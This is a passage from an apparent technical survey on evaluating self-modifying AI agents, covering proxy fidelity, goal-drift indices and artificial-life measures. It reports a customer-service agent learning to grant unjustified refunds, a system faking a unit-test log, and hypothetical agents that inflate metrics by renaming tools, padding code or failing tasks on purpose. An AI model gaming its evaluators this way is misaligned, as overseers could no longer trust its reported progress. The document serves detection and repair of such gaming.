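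Shao and colleagues tested toolmaking by giving agents 25 pairs of tasks in which a tool made for the first task could be dangerous in the second. On average, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases. This shows that toolmaking is risky, but it does not show that the agents became less safe, because there was no earlier measurement for comparison.

### Decline or gaming

Becoming more willing to write malicious code does not raise an agent's SWE-bench score. The agent's refusals declined because refusing less often did not lower its score. In metric gaming, the bad behaviour itself raises the score.

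Shao and colleagues also found gaming, which they call "deployment-time reward hacking". They simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds and tested it every ten rounds. Between rounds 50 and 60, the agent granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. It then began to associate refunds with high ratings, and its rate of unsafe answers jumped.

In a related test, the researchers wrote misleading memories for 40 cases. In more than 60% of them, several leading models chose actions that had earned good feedback in the past but harmed users or the business. Without memories, none of the models did so. This shows how strongly such memories influence agents, but not how often agents acquire them on their own.

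Developers can tell decline from gaming by restoring the lost behaviour and running the original evaluation again. If the score stays the same, the evaluation wasn't testing for the behaviour, and adding tests for it may be enough. If the score falls, the evaluation was rewarding the loss of the behaviour, and the developers have to change how the agent is scored, for instance by subtracting the cost of unjustified refunds from the service agent's rating.

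### Improvement Fidelity

Developers usually choose updates with a proxy, a cheap measure that stands in for performance in deployment. Improvement Fidelity, the concept that Wang and colleagues introduce, is the degree to which a proxy preserves the sign and order of real gains among the updates that an agent actually proposes. For an update from version π to version π′, the two gains are

proxy gain = V(π′) − V(π)

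real gain = J(π′, M[π′]) − J(π, M[π]),

where V is the proxy score, J is performance in deployment, and M[π] is the setting after it has responded to version π. Each version therefore faces the world that its own deployment produces.

A proxy can rank nearly all versions correctly and still choose the wrong update. Suppose an agent is at version D and a small edit would turn it into E:

| Version | Proxy score | Score in deployment |
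|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 20 | 20 |
| C | 30 | 30 |
| D (current) | 40 | 50 |
| E (proposed) | 50 | 40 |
| F | 60 | 60 |

The proxy orders 14 of the 15 possible pairs of versions correctly, but it misorders the versions before and after this update, showing a gain of 10 points where the real change is a loss of 10. With 100 versions and the same single error, it would order 4,949 of 4,950 pairs correctly.

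Proxy scores are especially unreliable for judging small edits. If every proxy score is within ε of the real one, the difference between two proxy scores can be off by up to 2ε. A proxy that is accurate to within 3 points is therefore certain to show a real gain as a gain only if the gain is larger than 6 points.

Wang and colleagues measured how often this affects decisions in 90 held-out cases, 30 each from two poker games and Melting Pot, a set of simulated worlds with several agents. Each case offered a fixed set of updates and the option to keep the current version. In 51 of the 90 cases (57%), none of the proxy's best choices was among the best choices in deployment. This count does not measure how much each wrong choice would reduce performance. The 57% is also not an estimate for coding agents, because all the cases were simulations in which the setting reacted to the agent.

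### Where to spend real tests

Testing every update in deployment is usually too expensive. PIVOT-KG, the validator that Wang and colleagues propose, spends a limited number of tests where they are most likely to improve the choice:

1. Score all the candidates with the proxy.
2. Use earlier updates with both kinds of score to estimate how far proxy gains usually differ from real ones.
3. For each untested candidate, estimate how much a real test would reduce the expected regret, which is the performance lost by not choosing the best option. Divide this by the cost of the test.
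4. Test the candidate with the highest value against the current version, under matched conditions.
5. Update the estimates, including those for similar untested candidates, and repeat until the budget runs out.
6. Choose the option with the highest expected gain, which may be the current version.

Suppose three candidates have expected gains of 10, 9 and 2 points, with uncertainties of 1, 5 and 1. The second is most worth testing because it could easily turn out to be the best. The third is so far behind that testing it would almost never change the decision.

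With two tests per case in Leduc poker, PIVOT-KG had an average regret of 0.009, compared with 0.046 when the tests were spread at random. Both methods used the same estimates, so the difference comes from the choice of tests. In Kuhn poker, regret barely changed (0.056 against 0.058), and the Melting Pot result was too uncertain to interpret. In a driving simulation with eight candidates and four tests, regret fell from 0.0435 to 0.0055. In an earlier driving experiment with a single test, however, PIVOT-KG had higher regret than random testing (0.0718 against 0.0492). The method seems useful when the tests are precise enough to tell the leading candidates apart, but it needs a record of real gains from earlier updates.

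### Indices of goal drift

Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026), in *SAHOO*, combine four measures of how far an agent's responses have moved from its original ones into a Goal Drift Index:

GDI = 0.38 × semantic + 0.12 × lexical + 0.21 × structural + 0.29 × distributional.

- Semantic drift is (1 − s) / 2, where s is the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the old and new responses.
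- Lexical drift is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their word frequencies, which is 0 if the frequencies are identical.
- Structural drift is the average relative change in features such as length and number of lines, with each change capped at 1.
- Distributional drift is the Wasserstein distance between the original and recent sets of representations, or roughly how far one set has to move to match the other.

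Sahoo and colleagues fitted the weights and an alarm threshold of 0.44 to experts' labels of which responses had drifted. They then had Qwen3-8B revise its answers to 189 tasks for up to 20 cycles. The average index was 0.335, and quality rose on all three kinds of task.

Sahoo and colleagues' validation is weak. They ran no comparison without monitoring, so they can't show that monitoring limited drift. They also report the size of the calibration set as both 6 and 18 tasks, and the share of tasks that converged as both 27.5% and 91.5%. On questions that test truthfulness, the average index was 0.354, well below the alarm threshold, even though they counted 170 rule violations, including 91 fabrications.

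The formula measures change in text, which can be a poor guide to change in goals. If an agent corrects an error and reorganises its answer, with component scores of 0.3, 0.5, 1 and 0.3, the index is 0.47, which raises an alarm. But if the agent changes "this dose is safe" to "this dose is not safe" in a long answer, all four components may stay near zero.

*Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025) measures behaviour more directly, by scoring how far an agent departs from a neutral baseline when it faces competing goals, or after it has pursued another goal as a means to its own. All the agents tested drifted more on long tasks with adversarial pressure. The experiments measure drift within one long context, but developers could run the same test on every saved version of a self-modifying agent.

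There seems to be no established index of rubric drift. *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026) checks evolving rubrics on fixed benchmarks with a frozen judging model, which tests how well they distinguish good answers from bad ones. A rubric could become much stricter without doing any worse on this check.

### Repeated runs from one start

Genuine improvement should raise the average score of many runs on outside tests, while drift makes the runs differ more from one another. Zeng and colleagues ran two improvement methods eight times from the same starting point and retested every intermediate version. The methods' own scores rose by 6.9 to 9.0 points, but on retesting the changes were between +0.4 and −3.2 points. By the last round, the runs' true quality had a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points.

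Repeating an experiment can also support a claim of growth. *RRSI* (2026) repeated every run of its main experiment once, and both runs improved on the starting agent on every set of tasks. On tasks from APEX-Agents, a benchmark outside the training distribution, the score rose from 34.2 to 37.9 in one run and to 38.2 in the other. Two runs are a small sample, but results this close would be unusual if drift had produced the gains.

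The number of runs needed to compare two methods depends on how much scores vary between runs. Zeng and colleagues calculate that detecting a 3.4-point difference takes about 5 runs of each method on a spreadsheet benchmark and 23 on Terminal-Bench. Self-improvement can add to this variation. In *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents* (2026), methods that build up a memory increased the variation between runs in 17 of 24 cases.

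### A lineage with randomly accepted changes

Developers can adapt the neutral shadow by starting a second lineage from the same agent. The same model proposes changes with the same prompt, and the developers accept the same number of changes as in the real run but choose them at random. If the real lineage does no better than the random one on outside tests, selection has produced no measurable improvement.

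Selection in real systems can be close to random. Zeng and colleagues found that a single test run identified the better of two candidates 49.7% of the time, even though the pool contained useful changes. In *PACE* (2026), a rule that accepted any change with a higher score let in 13 to 21 changes per run. A recheck without random sampling found that 72 to 100% of them were not improvements. Rules that required statistical evidence accepted fewer than one change per run.

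The random lineage is necessary because a language model's changes tend in particular directions even without selection. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had models rewrite small programs 300 times and accepted every valid change. The typical chain of rewrites visited only about 10 program structures, compared with about 143 for ordinary random mutation. Two lineages can therefore arrive at similar code because the model tends to produce it, rather than because the code works well. The number of structures also depended on the prompt, averaging 140 when it asked for "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation".

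### A fixed battery of old tasks

A regression battery is a fixed set of old tasks that developers run on every version to find lost abilities. In *SEAGym*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) repeated 80 training tasks after each of five rounds of self-modification. The agent solved 34 at the start and 43 at the end, but only 6 after the fourth round, because an edit had broken the code that builds its messages. The fifth round repaired that code, so comparing only the first and last versions would have missed the collapse.

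The totals also don't show losses on individual tasks. The final agent solved 13 tasks that the first had failed, but failed 4 that the first had solved. Zheng and colleagues define forgetting as the drop in the average score, or zero if there is no drop, so this agent's measured forgetting is zero despite those 4 failures.

But the four failures may be noise. In *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* (2026), an unchanged agent solved 30, 30 and 31 of 51 tasks in three runs, although 20 tasks changed outcome between runs. A task had about a 26% chance of changing outcome between any two runs. At that rate, an unchanged agent would appear to forget about 10 tasks out of 80 and learn another 10. Developers therefore need to run each version several times before they call a task forgotten.

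Measuring how much ability an agent has lost requires its score before self-modification. Yu and colleagues report that an agent solved 41.8% of simple tasks after ordinary self-modification and 52.8% with a method designed to preserve old abilities. The difference is evidence for that method, but without the original score we can't tell how much ability the agent lost in either case.

The battery should test behaviour that the main score ignores. For a coding agent, it should include requests for malicious code as well as old programming tasks.

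### Re-grading old work

When the rubric changes during a run, developers can compare the old and new standards by regrading the agent's saved work under the current rubric, without rerunning old versions of the agent. *When the Critic Falls Behind* (2026) describes a system that needs this check because it revises its rubric every round to target the agent's remaining weaknesses.

Suppose 50 old reports averaged 60 points when the agent wrote them, and its newest reports on the same topics average 75. If the old reports average 68 when graded again now, the rubric has become 8 points more lenient on that work, and only 7 points of the 15-point increase reflect a difference between the reports.

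Developers should also regrade the old reports under the old rubric, using the same judging model. If that average has also moved from 60, the judge has changed or its scores are noisy.

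## Applying artificial-life measures to agents that control their evaluators

Held-out tasks and regraded work can show that an agent has improved, but not whether it is still inventing anything. Artificial-life researchers designed their measures to detect continuing invention in organisms that had no access to the system that recorded the measurements. A self-modifying agent names its own tools, often writes its own logs and may decide what counts as new. Developers who want to use these measures therefore need to know how each one is affected when the agent interferes with it.

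### From organisms to agent archives

No published study seems to apply evolutionary activity statistics or MODES to language-model agents, but several studies have built parts of the method. The rewriting chains of Gurkan and colleagues, which accept every valid change, are half of a shadow comparison. For *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026), Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues recorded every program, parent and score in 121 runs in which language models rewrote programs for mathematical problems and programming contests. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents in a simulated world leave notes for one another, and a separate model traces which notes descend from which. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026), Earle, Kumar and colleagues replaced the human users of Picbreeder, a system for breeding images, with AI models and compared the results with the human archive.

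What follows is therefore a worked construction, with invented numbers except where a study is named.

Artificial-life measures probably apply to self-modifying agents too. *Evolved Open-Endedness in Cultural Evolution* (Borg, Buskell and colleagues, 2022) argues that evolution needs variation, reproduction and selection but not genes, so artificial-life methods can be used to study cultural traits. An agent's tools resemble cultural traits more than genes, because the agent can copy a tool from any stored version or combine several.

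| In artificial life | In a self-modifying agent |
|---|---|
| Organism | a version of the agent |
| Genome | its scaffold |
| Component | a tool, prompt passage, skill or rubric clause |
| Activity | the number of rounds with a logged use |
| Neutral shadow | a lineage that accepts the same number of changes at random |
| Fitness | the score on external tasks |

Activity has to be measured by use, because many archives never delete anything, and counters based on presence in the archive would all rise forever. Channon applies the same rule to genes, which count only while an organism expresses them. Each logged call to a tool counts as a use. Use of a prompt passage is harder to measure, because the model reads the passage every time, whether or not it has any effect. Developers have to remove the passage and see whether the agent's behaviour changes by more than its normal variation. Similarly,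 a rubric clause is in use if removing it changes a verdict when the judge regrades saved work.

MODES normally counts whole genomes, but in the example below, change and novelty count tools. Complexity is the number of tools whose removal would lower the agent's score, and ecology is the entropy of tool use.

### Ten tools become a hundred

Suppose an agent with ten tools has run for 100 rounds. It needs all ten, and has used one in 10 rounds, another in 20, and so on up to one it has used in all 100. It then replaces each tool with ten copies under new names, and each copy inherits the original's count. In the table, we assume that the copies last long enough to pass the persistence filter.

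| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity | 10 | 100 |
| Total activity | 550 | 5,500 |
| Mean activity | 55 | 55 |
| Median activity | 55 | 55 |
| New activity, for counts from 30 to 40 | 7 | 7 |
| New activity, counted once on reaching 30 | 0 | 52 |
| Change | 0 | 100 |
| Novelty | 0 | 100 |
| Ecology | 3.1 bits | 6.4 bits |
| Complexity | 10 | 0 |
| Held-out score | 60% | 60% |

Diversity and total activity rise tenfold, although the agent can do nothing new. Ecology rises by log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, no matter how unevenly the agent used its tools. The mean and median stay the same because every count now appears ten times.

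The two versions of new activity give different results. The original version, which uses a band of counts, stays at 7. Channon's later version uses a threshold. If the software identifies tools by name, 80 copies arrive with counts of at least 30, and all of them register as new. Their counts add up to 5,200, which divided by 100 tools gives a new activity of 52.

Measured complexity moves in the opposite direction. Removing any one copy does no harm because nine others can replace it, so removing tools one at a time doesn't identify any as important.

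Changing how activity counters are inherited doesn't solve the problem. Bedau and colleagues have each component inherit its parent's counter, so that the counter records the success of the whole lineage. If the counters of copied tools started from zero instead, total and mean activity would drop to zero even though the tools kept doing the same work.

### Idle calls, padding and self-judged novelty

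Now suppose the agent has its original ten tools and an eleventh that does nothing, which it has called in all 100 rounds. Mean activity is 59.1 and median activity is 60, whereas both were 55 with the original ten tools. The median offers little protection here, since one useless tool raises it and more could raise it much further.

The agent can also pad its code, which raises its complexity score if developers measure complexity by length. A knockout test would ignore padding that does nothing, but the agent could add a start-up check that stops the program if any piece is missing. With 100 pieces of padding and ten real tools, removing any one piece would then break the program, so single knockouts would count 110 essential parts. Dolson and colleagues warn of a similar error with fragile genomes.

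If the agent judges its own novelty, it can compare tools only by name, so that a renamed tool counts as new, or forget old tools and count them as new again. It can also inflate ANNECS, the count of solved challenges, by deliberately failing an easy task and solving it later.

| Measure | What the agent can do | How the measure fails | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity and ecology | split tools into renamed copies | the same tools look more varied | merge tools that behave alike |
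| Mean and median activity | call a useless tool every round | a useless tool looks valuable | external knockouts |
| New activity | rename old tools and keep their counts | old tools look new | outside logs and merging |
| Change and novelty | delete tools and restore them under new names | cycling looks like invention | a full history of behaviour |
| Complexity | make the program depend on padding | padding looks essential | test insertion as well as removal |
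| ANNECS | fail an easy task, then solve it | easy tasks look challenging | test stored versions separately |
| Novelty and learnability | choose what to predict, or delete memories | old results look surprising | an outside observer with a fixed loss |

### Four degrees of control over the evaluator

The severity of these problems depends on how much control the agent has over the evaluator. When the evaluator is hidden and fixed, renamed copies neither help nor harm the agent, so they can still accumulate by drift. Diversity, ecology, change and novelty can therefore rise without any improvement. Mean, median and new activity are more informative once developers subtract a shadow, because a tool that regularly outlasts the shadow has probably helped to raise the hidden score. However, a useless tool can also outlast the shadow if it arrived in the same edit as a useful one, since selection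 keeps or discards whole versions. Complexity is meaningful if developers run the knockouts on the hidden tasks. ANNECS has little value here, because the challenges that the agent sets itself may be unrelated to those tasks. Novelty and learnability remain meaningful if the observer is also out of the agent's reach.

When the agent can see the test, it can store each answer in a separate tool. Storing 100 answers this way raises diversity, ecology, change and novelty. If the agent uses the answers in every round, activity rises too, and knocking out any one of them lowers the score on the visible test. ANNECS can also rise if the agent generates variants of the visible tasks. An observer that looks only at the tools' text may find the answers both novel and learnable. If the agent can also edit the logs, it can set any measure based on them to any value.

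An agent that writes its own evaluator can make useless components necessary for passing it. It could write 100 tests, each passing only if the program calls a different copy of the same tool. Selection would then protect all 100 copies, while a shadow would lose some of them. Subtracting the shadow would make the copies look adaptive, so mean, median and new activity would be wrong. Complexity would be 100 if the knockouts used these tests. Diversity, ecology, change and novelty would count the copies as before, and ANNECS could rise with every test the agent wrote. If the agent also chose the observer's loss, it could make its tests appear novel and learnable.

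When the system replaces its evaluator during the search, the new evaluator may favour different tools. Useful old tools then fall out of use, so mean and median activity can drop while change, novelty and new activity jump. Diversity and ecology may also shift, even if the agent's ability stays the same. Complexity scores from different evaluators are not comparable, and neither are ANNECS counts if the standard for "solved" has changed. Observer-based novelty and learnability stay comparable only if the observer's loss function stays the same.

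### Outside logs and merging

The program that runs the tools can record every call in a file that the agent can't write to. This takes little work and prevents the agent from faking tool calls, as the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it wrote a fake log of unit tests, but the agent can still make real calls to a useless tool.

To merge copies, developers run every tool on the same inputs from external tasks and treat tools with the same outputs as one component. A component's count rises by one in each round in which the agent uses any of its tools. In the example, the 100 copies become ten components again, and diversity, activity and ecology return to their old values.

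Merging also corrects the opposite error. If the agent renamed a useful tool every 20 rounds and each name started from zero, no name would reach the threshold of 30. Harmless mutations caused the same problem in Geb.

The comparison has to use behaviour, because neither text nor structure is reliable. In Gurkan and colleagues' runs with the prompt for "a small mutation", a chain contained on average 52 different programs but hardly more than one structure, so counting texts would greatly exaggerate the variety. But counting structures can hide real differences, because their scheme gives the same structure to a program that turns left and one that turns right.

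Testing 100 tools on 50 inputs takes 5,000 short runs, most of which don't need a language model. But an agent can make copies of a tool appear distinct by giving them trivial differences, such as rounding results to different numbers of decimal places. If developers ignore small differences, they may merge tools that differ in some rare but important case. No general procedure can determine whether any two programs always behave alike.

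Separating novelty from cycling also requires a full history of behaviour. In the typical run that Pelleriti and colleagues studied, about 30% of added lines were identical to lines the same lineage had deleted, usually about five iterations earlier. This share grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. A change metric would count these restored lines, but a novelty metric with a complete record would not. To store the record in little memory, Dolson and colleagues recommend a Bloom filter, which sometimes misclassifies a new item as old but never an old item as new.

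### Knockouts on external tasks

Knockouts on external tasks identify useless tools, stored answers and copies that exist only to pass the agent's own tests, because removing any of them leaves the external score unchanged. The tasks have to be external because systems can overfit to the tests they are scored on. When Pelleriti and colleagues rescored contest programs on private tests, two of the four systems had overfitted on at least 30% of their problems. On one problem, one system's private result improved by 1,606 rating points, while another's fell by 1,610 even though its public score had risen.

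Measuring the effect of a knockout precisely takes many task attempts. If removing a tool changes the outcome of a fifth of the tasks, the difference in score on n tasks has a standard error of about √(0.2 / n). To detect a loss of 2 percentage points at two standard errors, developers need about 2,000 tasks. Testing the full agent and ten versions with one tool missing would then take 22,000 attempts. If the test has a false-positive rate of 5%, about five out of 100 useless components will also appear to matter by chance.

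Single knockouts still miss the value of tools that can replace each other. Suppose two search tools can each do the other's job, and the agent loses 10 points only if both are missing. Testing every pair would reveal this loss, but ten tools make 45 pairs, which would take another 90,000 attempts. A hundred tools make 4,950 pairs, and testing pairs would still miss a job that any of three tools can do.

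Developers can divide the credit using the Shapley value, which averages a tool's contribution over every order in which the tools could be added. Whichever search tool comes first adds 10 points and the other adds nothing, so each gets 5. An exact calculation for ten tools requires scores for all 1,024 combinations, but a random sample of orders gives an estimate. Developers can also remove tools until removing any other would lower the score, as Moreno does with genomes. This takes less computation but identifies only one set of tools that is enough to maintain the score.

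The start-up check requires the opposite test. Developers add each new component to the first version of the agent, which has no such check, and see whether the score rises. Padding won't raise the first version's score, even if the later version depends on it. This test misses tools that work only in combination, so developers may have to add related tools together.

Knockout results also leak information about the tasks, so developers need a separate set for the final score.

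### Shadows reset to the real agent

As in Geb, developers regularly reset the shadow to match the real agent. A tool gains a point of normalised activity whenever it survives an interval in the real agent but not in the shadow. Normalised activity can fall below zero, as de Pinho and Sinapayen found in the Tree of Life Simulation. An agent with many old tools could show the same pattern if its selection protected them no better than chance.

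The shadow has to use the same model and prompt as the real agent. Models differ widely in how much they vary their changes, so a shadow built with a different model would give a misleading estimate of what chance alone can produce. Over 300 rewrites without selection, Gurkan and colleagues got as few as 6 different programs, all with the same structure, from Claude Sonnet 4, and as many as 301 programs with 225 structures from GPT-5 Mini with reasoning.

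Comparing an agent with its shadow can understate a tool's value if the tool has copies. Suppose random changes delete three of the shadow's ten tools in each interval, and the real agent keeps all of them. Each tool then has a 30% chance per interval of disappearing from the shadow, so its expected normalised activity after ten intervals is 3. If there are ten copies of every tool and developers have merged them for counting, three deletions can't remove all the copies of any tool, and the expected value is 0. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping only one copy of each tool before they start the shadow.

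A shadow needs about as many proposed changes as the real run, plus enough test runs to see which tools it uses. Even a perfect shadow removes only the effect of luck. If the agent's evaluator rewards calls to the useless tool, the real agent will keep that tool while the shadow sometimes loses it. The useless tool then gets the same expected value of 3 as a useful one, so shadows cannot replace external knockouts.

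### An observer the agent can't reach

*TerraLingua* keeps its observer separate from the agents. Agents in its world have limited lifespans, but their notes can outlive them, and later agents can read and edit those notes. After a run, the observer, a language model, reads the logs and infers how the notes are related. In one case, it traced a detailed plan for sharing energy back to records of first encounters. The agents can't see the observer's judgements, so they can't adapt to them.

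Such an observer can detect kinds of innovation that nobody listed in advance, but the amount it must read grows with the length of the run. If it reads only a tool's name and documentation, it may also mistake a renamed copy with an impressive description for a breakthrough. Developers should therefore show it how each tool behaves and hide the names. For a self-modifying agent, they can also take ancestry from the record of edits instead of using a model to infer it. If they use the observer's reports to decide which versions survive, the search will start to select for whatever gets a favorable report.

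An observer also needs a baseline for comparison. Sakana AI's *The AI Picbreeder Experiment* compared images made by AI agents with an archive of images made by people. It found that the agents kept returning to similar images and made smaller conceptual leaps than people did. When the agents had varied personalities, some runs approached or matched the human archive in the diversity of their subjects. With such an archive, an observer can judge whether a diversity score is high or low, but few self-modifying agents work on tasks that have one.

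ANNECS needs similar separation. To find out whether a new task is difficult, developers can run stored versions of the agent on it themselves, without telling those versions the purpose. This prevents the current agent from reporting a false failure. The check would not work if the stored versions also failed on purpose, and a difficult task may still be pointless.

### What the measures add to a held-out score

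The repair that exposes useless components depends on external tasks. Developers who have such tasks could score the agent on them directly, so they may reasonably ask why they need tools, counters and shadows.

The held-out score determines whether an agent has improved, regardless of how much activity artificial-life measures record. But the same rise in score can come from different kinds of change. Suppose two agents both climb steadily from 60% to 70% on held-out tasks. In the first, restoring three numerical settings to their old values removes the whole gain, and the new tools contribute nothing. In the second, five tools added at different times contribute 2 points each. The score curves look the same, but only the second agent has kept producing new tools that work.

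Pelleriti and colleagues found evidence that this distinction matters in practice. They took programs from the middle of search runs on mathematical problems and tuned their numerical settings with a standard optimiser, using only 24 evaluations per program. In 13 of 15 comparisons, the tuned program matched or beat the best program from the full run. In the most extreme case, the tuned program scored 0.886, compared with 0.521 for the full run. Later rounds could still have produced new ideas, but the final scores are not evidence that they did.

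Looking at individual changes can also show where a search wastes effort. In those runs, the most common edits tuned numerical settings, but changes to a program's architecture had odds of raising its score about 1.6 times those of other edits. Developers could use such results, unlike a single final score, to change what the agent tries next.

The measures can't predict how long innovation will continue, and an agent that has added five useful tools may never find a sixth. Applying them in full to every version also takes too much computation. A practical compromise is to log and merge components throughout a run, and to run knockouts only on a few versions where the held-out score or new activity changes noticeably. If new activity stays high while the held-out score stays flat, the new tools may be useless, or the test may be too easy to show their value. Testing the agent on harder external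 tasks can help distinguish these explanations.
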